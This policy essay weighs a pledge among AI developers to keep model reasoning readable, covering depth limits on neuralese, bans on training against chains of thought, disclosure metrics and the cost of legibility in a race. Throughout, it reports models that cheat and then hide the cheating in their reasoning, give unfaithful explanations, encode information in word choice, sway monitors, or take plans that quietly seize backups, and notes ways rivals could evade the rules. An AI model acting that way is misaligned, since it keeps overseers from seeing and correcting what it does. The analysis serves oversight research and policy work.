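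A numerical limit can deal with such designs. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts the heavy operations, such as multiplying large matrices, that a model performs one after another without going through text. It puts current reasoning models at up to 500 and sets its threshold at 10,000. That threshold would exclude a model that thinks for a long time in vectors, but not one that ran through 500 operations ten times before writing each word, since that model would reach only 5,000. A cap of 1,000 would exclude both and still allow models twice as deep as today's deepest.

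Researchers at Google DeepMind have a formal measure of this kind called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report it for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. A company could express the figure as a multiple of a freely downloadable model's depth, calculated by the same published method. A pledge could set its limit in the same unit.

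The auditor might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report violations to the auditor. Not having to reveal designs would make the rule much easier for rivals to accept. The auditor could also determine a design's depth before the company pays for a full training run.

The most likely way to evade the limit is to move unreadable reasoning from inside one model into the messages between several. Agents that share parts of their internal memory could communicate in ways nobody can read while adding little to the measured depth. The rule therefore has to cover what models send each other. Even then, it doesn't address reasoning that stays in text but drifts into a private shorthand, or models of an ordinary design that learn to do more reasoning without writing it out.

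### Banning a kind of training

A training rule would forbid companies from penalising a model for the thoughts it writes down in its reasoning, or rewarding it for reasoning that looks wholesome. A 2025 experiment by OpenAI shows why companies might want such a rule. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) recounts how researchers penalised a model during training for writing down thoughts about cheating. The model cheated less but didn't stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

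Companies can produce the same effect without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues note that the part of a model that writes the reasoning usually overlaps with the part that writes the answer, so training the answers to please people may make the reasoning more pleasing too. A company might also read its models' reasoning to find training tasks they cheat on, fix those tasks and train again. After several rounds, it may have selected for models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Both practices are ordinary, and the second is responsible. A rule broad enough to cover them would forbid much of how companies now train models, but a narrow rule would leave many other ways to produce the same effect. For example, a company could reward brevity to save money, and the model might leave out the incriminating steps first.

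Outsiders also have almost no way to detect a breach. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored 21 things that developers could disclose. They called training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but gave its disclosure 1 out of 5 for how well a third party could verify it. A signatory could reasonably promise to avoid such training, and an employee might report it for breaking the promise. But its rivals would be unwise to let their own obligations depend on whether it kept that promise.

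### Hubinger's rule on results

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started a debate in 2026 with a post titled *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese and/or training against chains of thought*. He observed that companies mainly argue that their current models are safe because the models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends heavily on being able to read the models' reasoning. He thinks neuralese is bad almost entirely to the extent that it makes sabotage easier to hide, so a rule should test for that directly.

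Labs would agree to use a model, even internally, only if it fails a test of covert sabotage. Broadly, testers give the model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and try hard to bring out its abilities while a monitor watches. The monitor may use any technique that the lab uses in practice. The test measures whether the model could do the harmful task undetected, regardless of whether it would choose to.

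The rule leaves the method of oversight open. People who think neuralese is harmless, because researchers will learn to interpret the vectors, can show they are right by passing the test. A lab whose model is too good at evasion can improve its monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to watch. The rule also applies to ordinary models that have learned to reason without writing out their steps, which an architecture rule would miss. One commenter liked it for that reason but noted that it is partly a cap on capability. Hubinger didn't expect a full ban at first, and suggested starting with a joint statement by the labs, a call for legislation or a transparency requirement.

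A respondent thought this better than no commitment but preferred a rule on architecture, mainly because of timing. A lab gets the test result only after its staff have put enormous effort into a model it badly wants to use. The staff must then argue about whether the testers tried hard enough, whether an improved monitor is good enough and whether the test resembles real use. The respondent expected those arguments to be biased towards deployment every time. Changing the architecture would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the lab would probably settle for extra training that appears to fix the problem.

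The three-developer example illustrates how much the timing matters. In it, a developer gets 5 by complying along with its rivals and 6 by secretly cheating, so cheating gains it 1. If complying also means discarding a finished model, which lowers its payoff by a further 3, complying is worth only 2 and cheating gains it 4. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must then exceed 8 rather than 2 to deter cheating.

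The respondent also objected that such tests cover a few known kinds of misbehaviour, whereas someone reading a chain of thought may notice something unexpected. Neuralese might also make models more likely to scheme, which a test of what they can hide doesn't address.

On timing, Hubinger replied that he thought it would be easier to remove neuralese from the next training run once there was clear evidence that it damaged monitoring than to stop it beforehand without that evidence.

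The respondent agreed that evidence would help, but doubted that it would arrive in time. The first model with a new architecture might be no harder to monitor, but unwritten reasoning might then improve faster with each generation. Suppose models of the old design can do 10% of some set of dangerous tasks without writing anything down, and this share rises by 2 points per generation. With the new design, the share also starts at 10% but rises by 6 points per generation. The two designs are equal in the first generation, 4 points apart in the second and 8 points apart in the third. If the test is accurate only to within 5 points, the company won't see a clear difference until the third generation, by which time its engineers will have built everything around the new design. The respondent concluded that the best time for the fight is now, before companies have invested heavily and while politicians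 are interested.

For a pledge between rivals, the respondent has the better argument. Hubinger's rule asks each company to judge its own finished model honestly when it most wants a particular answer, and its competitors can't watch it do so. The measurements aren't ready either. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. "Verifying" and "auditing" may therefore be premature. A results rule would have to fix the test, the monitor and the pass mark in advance, which would give companies a reason to train for the test.

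But Hubinger is right that an architecture rule could forbid a harmless design and allow a dangerous one. The respondent proposed combining a ban on neuralese with the tests, so that developers could rely less on the tests. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest another combination in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays on advanced AI. They would preserve transparent architectures through company commitments or regulation, and require a developer that departs from chain of thought to demonstrate that monitorability hasn't suffered. This would work best if the developer had to demonstrate it on a small prototype, since otherwise the argument would again be about a finished model.

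### Publishing measurements instead

The respondent also proposed that labs commit to publishing monitorability results rather than to achieving a particular score, with a third party vouching for the methods. Labs would then have less reason to distort the tests, and could include tests too experimental to rely on when deciding whether a model may be used.

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, work this idea out in detail. They argue that monitoring depends on a chain of five conditions, and choose an indicator for each:

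- *Access.* Qualified third parties can read the model's raw reasoning and check the relevant facts about its architecture, to see whether it still needs to reason in text.
- *Naturalness.* A grader rates how easily a person could follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).
- *Faithfulness.* Several tests compare the reasoning with what really determined the answer.
- *Detection.* The developer reports what share of harmful behaviour gets past its monitor.
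- *Uplift.* The developer reports how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

The July 2026 version of the paper had four indicators and treated access separately. The updated version added architecture to the access indicator because Astra showed that a model can keep its chain of thought but rely on it less.

OpenAI's 2025 research gives an example of uplift. When a model quit its tests early to make it look as if they had passed, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%, an uplift of 35 points. If the uplift fell to 5 points, either the reasoning would have become less informative or monitoring of actions would have improved. Either way, the case for a burdensome legibility rule would be weaker.

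Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three as reporting uplift fully and every other indicator partially. Davies and Bearman conclude that full reporting is feasible because at least one developer already reports each indicator, but that is true only if partial reports count. The developers also use different definitions and tests, so their scores can't be compared. For example, only Google DeepMind used the kind of naturalness measure that Davies and Bearman recommend.

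The argument for disclosure resembles the argument for a conditional commitment. Most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will too. Shared disclosure would provide that assurance without restricting what anyone builds. It would also embarrass companies that let monitorability decline.

This could help developers that are held back by fear, but it reassures them only when the news about their rivals is good. In September OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra compared with its earlier models, and said that Astra could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. OpenAI released the model despite a lot of criticism. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. A rival that had kept its own models readable only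 because it assumed OpenAI was doing the same would now have less reason to continue.

Making the measurements comparable also conflicts with preventing companies from gaming them. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can't optimise for them and can adopt better ones as they appear. But a trigger requires a common test, because a condition such as "when all three companies report an uplift of at least 20 points" is meaningless if each company measures uplift differently. Signatories could resolve this by agreeing on one test for each quarter and letting the auditor choose the examples, while each company also reports whatever else it likes.

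### What developers have promised about readable reasoning

Companies have said a good deal about protecting chain of thought, but little of it would constrain them. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and deploying models. The signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they signed as individuals. Most of the paper's examples are things developers "might" do, such as returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declined during training. Developers might also consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacked a readable chain of thought, and document the decision if they deployed the model.

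They were also wary of stronger promises. They thought it plausible that directly supervising a model's reasoning could make the model substantially safer, even if it also made the model somewhat harder to monitor. A firm commitment to preserve chain of thought exactly as it is could rule out such supervision.

The Frontier Model Forum made the same exception in January 2026. Besides its two "all else equal" norms on training and architecture, it asked developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. They might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. That case is easy because the gain is small and the loss is large. The Forum gave no guidance on changes that make a model much more capable and somewhat harder to read, though competition is likely to force developers to decide on such changes. In *Suspicious Minds*,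 O'Keefe and Winter (2026) would drop the "all else equal" qualifier, arguing that capability advances "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".

Astra was the first serious test of these norms. Constantin notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change. OpenAI did report that Astra was harder to monitor, though it hasn't definitively confirmed how the design differs. It largely did what the paper asked and still built a less monitorable model, because a company can fully comply with a norm of reporting and considering such changes and then go ahead with them.

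Later statements have mostly been about access. Anthropic said in October that it would "generally seek" to share facts about a model's architecture with outside evaluators when they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of leaks. Google DeepMind said it may let outsiders see raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific need for assurance. Either kind of access would help an auditor, but the company would still decide whether to grant it.

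Developers appear to have made no agreement on neuralese between August and early December 2026. The White House Accord came closest in form, because rivals signed a common text. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but none of its steps concerns how models reason. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, shortly before the column appeared on 2 December, but those pleas don't commit any of them to restrict neuralese.

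### When people can read the reasoning but not understand the plan

Signatories could comply with a legibility pledge without achieving its purpose, which is to let people know what an AI system is going to do and why. A rule on architecture or training gives people text to read, but the text may leave out that information.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reflected how they reached their answers by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, it mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News. In the other cases, readers would have seen a tidy argument for the answer, with no sign that the model had taken it from the hint.

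Tomek Korbak thinks researchers overstate this problem. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he argued that they focus too much on tasks that a model can do without writing anything, where the reasoning may be just for show. On harder tasks the model needs to reason in writing, and he cited research in which faithfulness rose reliably with difficulty. This is reassuring about elaborate sabotage, which takes planning, but less so about harmful acts that need little thought. Models can also do more each year without written reasoning.

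Even necessary notes can mislead. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words themselves have little to do with it. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each calls for a separate test:

1. Give the model a cue that changes its answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
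2. Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and check whether the model does worse.
3. Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether the model does worse, which would suggest that the exact words carried something hidden.

A model could also deliberately shape its reasoning if it knew someone was watching. OpenAI found Astra substantially better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessors, and Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model with this ability might not use it, but a pledge that covers only architecture and training wouldn't stop the ability from growing.

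Someone also has to read the reasoning. If a company's agents write ten million words of it a day, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, the company would need 84 full-time readers. In practice, other AI systems read most of it, and they can accept it too readily. Davies and Bearman list this as a known failure, in which a monitor lets harmful activity pass because the model's reasoning persuades it that the activity is allowed. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

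Companies sometimes don't monitor their models' reasoning at all. A commenter in the Hubinger debate asked how companies could still rely on monitoring after a year of incidents that it had failed to prevent. OpenAI says its monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face attack if it had been running. If so, the agents' reasoning was readable, but this didn't help because no monitor was checking it. A legibility pledge should therefore require signatories to monitor the reasoning as well as preserve it.

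A person can follow every step of a plan without understanding it. *limits to legibility* gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined a search through possible moves with a neural network that judged them. Anyone who knows the rules can read the search, because it is only a series of board positions, but the reason one position is better than another is in the neural network. Similarly, an AI system that reorganises a company's computer network might write out 400 steps in plain English, and an engineer could approve each of them without seeing that together they give the system control of the backups.

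A pledge could require the system to explain its plan briefly and wait for approval before taking any major step. But the system would write that explanation for its approver, and training would reward explanations that win approval. The explanation might therefore be less honest than the rough notes that a training rule protects. An auditor would need to check whether the approved plan matches the reasoning in those notes and the actions that followed.

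### A sample pledge

A workable pledge would probably use three of the four rules, each for a different purpose, and leave out the results rule. The limit on architecture suits the clause that can release other signatories, because an auditor can check compliance early by measuring a number. The training rule would be a duty, and employees could report their bosses for breaking it. Published measurements would replace Hubinger's test. They show how well monitoring works but don't determine whether a company may use a model, which avoids some of the antitrust risk of a joint restriction on releases.

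Who would sign depends on where the limit is set. By Pachocki's account, Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, so a limit near that level might let OpenAI keep the design it already sells while stopping it from going much further. That would make the pledge easier for OpenAI to accept, but it would leave in place the loss of monitorability that Astra has already brought. A stricter limit would protect more, but could require some signatories to give up more than they are willing to.

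The sample pledge below includes a second limit, an idea taken from the naval treaties, so that one company's breach doesn't end the rule for everyone. It expires after two years, partly to address Korbak and colleagues' worry about locking in today's methods.

> In general-purpose models that we begin training after this pledge takes effect, we will keep opaque serial depth below twice that of the reference model in the annex. Our models will communicate with each other only in readable text. We will not reward or penalise what their reasoning says. We will monitor that reasoning wherever the models can act, and publish the five measurements in the annex every quarter. The group is Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and any other developer may join on the same terms. This pledge binds us 30 days after all three companies have given the registrar signed copies of this text. A signature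 expires after one year if the pledge has not taken effect. A single auditor will examine every signatory's designs, training records and monitoring each quarter, and hear from employees in confidence. It will notify the registrar of any breach within ten days. If a signatory exceeds the depth limit and does not correct this within 60 days, the limit for the others doubles. The pledge ends after two years, or when an equivalent law takes effect.

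## How much cost a conditional legibility pledge could bear

In the three-developer example, a pledge that everyone signs is worthwhile at any cost between 3 and 9. Below 3, each developer would adopt the rule without a pledge. For real developers, the cost would mostly be computing power. The monitorability tax is the computing power or performance that a developer gives up to keep its models' reasoning readable. With a threefold tax, a readable model needs three times as much computing power as an unreadable one to get the same results.

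A pledge to use readable designs keeps signatories from falling behind one another, but an outsider can still overtake them. Suppose a readable design needs twice as much computing power as an unreadable one to get the same results, and three signatories have 100 units each. Each gets the results that 50 units would give with the unreadable design. An outsider with 60 units would normally be well behind them, but it moves ahead if it uses the unreadable design while they keep the readable one.

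Everyone would also lose some benefits of AI, even if every developer in the world signed the pledge. Customers would pay more or wait longer for answers, and research that needs a lot of computing power, including medical research, would take longer.

### Measurements of the tax

OpenAI measured one form of the tax in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the computing power of the smallest, then gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well.

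The results suggest that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power because it writes more. With the same computing power, the large model could reason for longer and perform slightly better than the smaller one, but it would be much harder to monitor.

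OpenAI trained each model only once, tested the models on the kinds of task they were trained on, and did not count the time users spend waiting. All the models reasoned in text, so the experiment shows what a developer gives up by choosing the more readable of two such models. A developer might give up much more by rejecting neuralese.

The published evidence on neuralese itself comes from small models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier neuralese methods matched written reasoning in models the size of GPT-2 (2019) but fell further behind as models grew. A new method, LOTUS, matched written reasoning on school maths problems in a model with 3 billion parameters, still tiny by frontier standards. LOTUS finished reasoning 6.9 times faster than a model that reasoned in ordinary sentences, but only 2.5 times faster than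 one that reasoned in bare mathematical expressions.

Much of the larger speed-up therefore seems to come from avoiding wordiness. A signatory could get some of that speed-up by training models to write tersely, although rewarding brevity can itself make their reasoning harder to monitor. Faster reasoning also doesn't necessarily use less compute, because a design can save time by doing more work in parallel.

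*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) studied a coding model that runs its internal state through the same layers again before it writes anything. One extra pass worked best, which suggests that signatories might lose little performance under a limit of about twice the usual depth, like the one in the sample pledge. Combining the extra pass with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate improvements, so developers may want to keep written reasoning even if nothing obliges them to. A ban on any extra pass would reduce performance more than the limit would, because signatories would lose both the pass's own benefit and the boost it gives to written reasoning.

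The theoretical case for neuralese is stronger than these results. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares how much information a model can pass from one step of reasoning to the next. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, each reliable to two bits, could carry 8,000 bits, or nearly 500 times as much. This is the most the model could pass on, and it doesn't predict how much better the model will perform. Earlier methods failed in larger models, which suggests that it is hard to train a model to use the extra capacity.

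### Two guesses about the future

Delaney and colleagues asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time companies build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The median guess was tenfold, but the guesses varied hugely. One of the paper's three authors separately guessed that neuralese would probably win out if the penalty for avoiding it was more than about threefold.

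The people surveyed were guessing about designs that nobody had yet made to work at scale, and the threefold limit was one researcher's hunch about how companies would behave. If both guesses are right, a pledge might work for some years but would eventually fail.

Better training methods could lower the tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep the information that determines its output in its written reasoning, so that a monitor can use the reasoning to look for problems nobody anticipated during training. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because of pressure to compress it. A developer might then be able to use a cheaper training method and restore monitorability afterwards.

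However, the method works by shaping what the model writes. The sample pledge forbids companies from rewarding or penalising the content of a model's reasoning, so it would need an exception for this training, and an auditor would have to distinguish it from training that only makes the reasoning look good. The method also can't help with reasoning that a model never writes down.

### Converting the tax into time

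An outsider that switches to an unreadable design immediately gains efficiency relative to the signatories. One can measure how much this matters in a race by how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it improves by a factor of *g* to the power *t* in *t* years. If the unreadable design is *T* times as efficient, switching to it is therefore worth ln *T* / ln *g* years of progress.

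Take *g* = 10 as an illustration. A threefold tax then costs about six months, and a tenfold tax costs a year.

Published estimates of *g* vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3 for improvements in algorithms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its estimates directly on newer models that matched older ones with less computing power. It reports yearly improvements from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as quite unreliable.

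The computing power used to train the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Multiplying that by 3 for better algorithms gives a combined improvement of about 15-fold a year. This is the fairer figure to compare with a lead measured in months, since algorithms and computing power both affect how fast the frontier moves.

| Improvement per year | Delay from a threefold tax | Delay from a tenfold tax | Tax that uses up a four-month lead | Tax that uses up a nine-month lead |
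|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low estimate, algorithms only) | 19 months | 40 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 (common estimate, algorithms only) | 12 months | 25 months | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 (illustration) | 6 months | 12 months | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 15 (algorithms and computing power) | 5 months | 10 months | 2.5 | 7.6 |

The last two columns are included because estimates of the American lead over China also differ. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the lead in research and development at a few months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and US companies try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with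 US* (2026) that the performance gap was only about 3%, the lowest on record. To convert that percentage into months, we would need to know how fast scores on the same tests are rising.

A tenfold tax would use up even a nine-month lead at every rate in the table. A threefold tax would fit within a nine-month lead at the two faster rates, but not within a four-month lead at any rate in the table. The signatories' lead over American outsiders such as Meta and xAI may be different.

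These calculations assume that the tax is a one-time factor, so a signatory falls behind once and then keeps pace. If the tax grows, the signatory keeps falling further behind. For example, if the tax starts at a factor of 1 (no tax) and doubles every year while efficiency improves tenfold a year, the signatory is about seven months behind after two years and eleven months behind after three.

Past progress gives some reason to worry about this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the efficiency gained in pretraining came from a few large changes, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. These gains were also much larger for models trained with a lot of computing power than for small ones. If neuralese were another change of that size, tests on small models would understate the tax, and a ban would reduce the rate of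 progress.

The calculation also treats computing power saved while running a model as equivalent to computing power saved while training it. Making a model more expensive to run affects a company's prices first. It also affects research, because training a reasoning model involves having it work through huge numbers of problems.

### Whether the lead should set the limit

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he thinks the Chinese projects could pull ahead, take risks that American companies avoid, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

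If he is right, legibility has to compete with every other use of the lead. A nine-month lead could cover a six-month delay for legibility and three months of extra safety testing, but not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. He is somewhat more relaxed in his November essay, where, according to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

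Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would allow much less. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes him warning that slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. If AI progresses tenfold a year, a month's delay is equivalent to a tax of about 20%. The monitoring OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack used roughly that much extra computing power, so it would be close to the limit by Zuckerberg's standard.

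Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to set any limit. China might have worse models but use AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a small advantage on a test does not turn into military dominance by itself. He agrees that democracies need AI good enough to defend themselves, but he would ask which capability an outsider would gain and whether the other side could counter it. For a legibility pledge, the question would be what a rival could do with a cheaper unreadable model that it couldn't already do with a readable one. It would be a serious problem if the rival could suddenly run many more hacking agents, but not if it only got a cheaper customer-service assistant.

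Subtracting the tax from today's gap is also problematic. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. Some of China's capability comes from its own computing power, talent and data, but some comes from smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs of American models. The part that depends on American models would slow down with them. A Chinese developer could still apply an unreadable design to whatever it had copied, so a legibility pledge might slow it less than a general slowdown would.

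Parrack goes further and says the American lead is in effect an illusion if China can steal models or research secrets overnight. In his view, the real advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace may lose little time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If readable reasoning prevented one such setback, it could make up for much of what a lab loses by keeping reasoning readable, provided that loss is small.

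Parrack writes about companies that limit their research but go on deploying AI. A legibility tax is different because it also makes deployed models need more computing power to run. If Chinese developers used unreadable designs and American ones did not, a threefold tax would reduce the ninefold national advantage in computing power to threefold, and a leading lab's advantage from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. A tenfold tax would put the Americans behind on both measures. A tax of up to about threefold therefore looks more bearable when the American lead is measured in computing power than when it is measured as four months, but a tenfold tax is still too high.

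### Matching the remedy to the tax

Delaney and colleagues argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society of keeping AI monitorable. If the tax is low, a voluntary agreement among companies may be enough. If it is higher, a government could require monitorable reasoning from every advanced model in its jurisdiction, or refuse to buy models without it. If governments fear that development would move abroad, they need an international agreement.

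The lead-time calculation gives a rough idea of how large a tax each kind of commitment might bear. With tenfold yearly progress, a 20% tax delays signatories by one month, which the leading companies could probably tolerate even if several competitors refused to join. A twofold tax delays them by almost four months. American companies that hadn't signed could then gain an advantage over those that had, so a federal law covering both would work better than a pledge. A tenfold tax delays them by a year, and a law that bound only American companies would probably give China the lead.

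An international agreement is hardest to keep when countries need it most. According to The Patriot Post, Amodei thinks one would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. A country that secretly broke a legibility agreement would gain a month if the tax were 20%, but a year if it were tenfold. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building verification systems now, whatever the tax turns out to be. That seems sensible, because the tax may grow before those systems are ready.

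They also recommend that companies publish monitorability tests and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control new architectures, in case the effort to preserve existing ones fails. Better measurements would help companies judge whether they can accept what a pledge would make them give up. Companies signing now would be relying on results from small models and a survey of guesses.

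### If the pledge collapses

A pledge that delays neuralese and then fails could be worse than no pledge. The author who guessed at the threefold limit also worried about a "gold rush", in which companies put huge amounts of computing power into the newly permitted designs and capability suddenly jumps.

Suppose the tax is tenfold, efficiency improves tenfold a year, and the pledge ends after two years. If companies captured the whole gain within three months, they would make 15 months' worth of progress in those three months: 12 from escaping the tax and three from the usual improvement. If computing power kept growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, the first large neuralese models could also use 25 times as much of it as they would have when the pledge was signed. Without a pledge, companies might have adopted the new designs in stages, and researchers could have studied the problems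 in weaker models first.

A jump that large is unlikely to happen so quickly, because companies would need time to make the new designs work at scale. But the sample pledge covers only general-purpose models, so a company could prepare to scale up by perfecting neuralese in small specialised ones. Banning those prototypes too would slow a rush, but it would also stop signatories from learning how to interpret neuralese before anyone depends on it. Allowing small prototypes and having the auditor record them would be better.

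The danger also grows with the tax, because a higher tax gives signatories more reason to leave and produces a bigger jump in progress when they do. With a 20% tax, a sudden end to the pledge would release only about a month of progress, so elaborate precautions would hardly be worthwhile.

For a larger tax, signatories could lift the restriction gradually. If a tenfold gain came in four equal steps, six months apart, each step would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.8, or three months' worth of progress. This would be fairly easy to arrange with the depth limit, because signatories can raise it a little at a time, and companies could check whether monitorability falls after each increase. But the gains might be unequal. In *LoopCoder-v2*, a single extra pass was the best setting, so the first increase in depth could bring most of the benefit. The early steps should therefore be small.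 A gradual release would also leave signatories at a disadvantage for longer if an outsider has already adopted the new design.

A notice period would require a company to tell the registrar, say, six months before leaving. Governments and safety researchers would have time to prepare, and the other signatories could try to persuade the company to stay. But notice would not make the jump to unreadable models any smaller, because the company's rivals would probably use the same six months to prepare their own, and all of them might switch on the same day.

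Fixed review dates let signatories reconsider the limit when they have better measurements of the tax. But if the review coincides with the end of the pledge, companies have a reason to prepare new designs to use as soon as it expires. The review should happen well before then, and each company should decide for itself whether to renew, since a joint vote could raise antitrust concerns.

Gradual release is the only one of these terms that makes the jump smaller, so it matters most if the tax is high. The sample pledge could use all three. The auditor would publish an estimate of the tax after 18 months, and companies would have to give six months' notice if they didn't intend to renew. If the pledge then ended, the depth limit would rise in steps over the next two years instead of disappearing at once.
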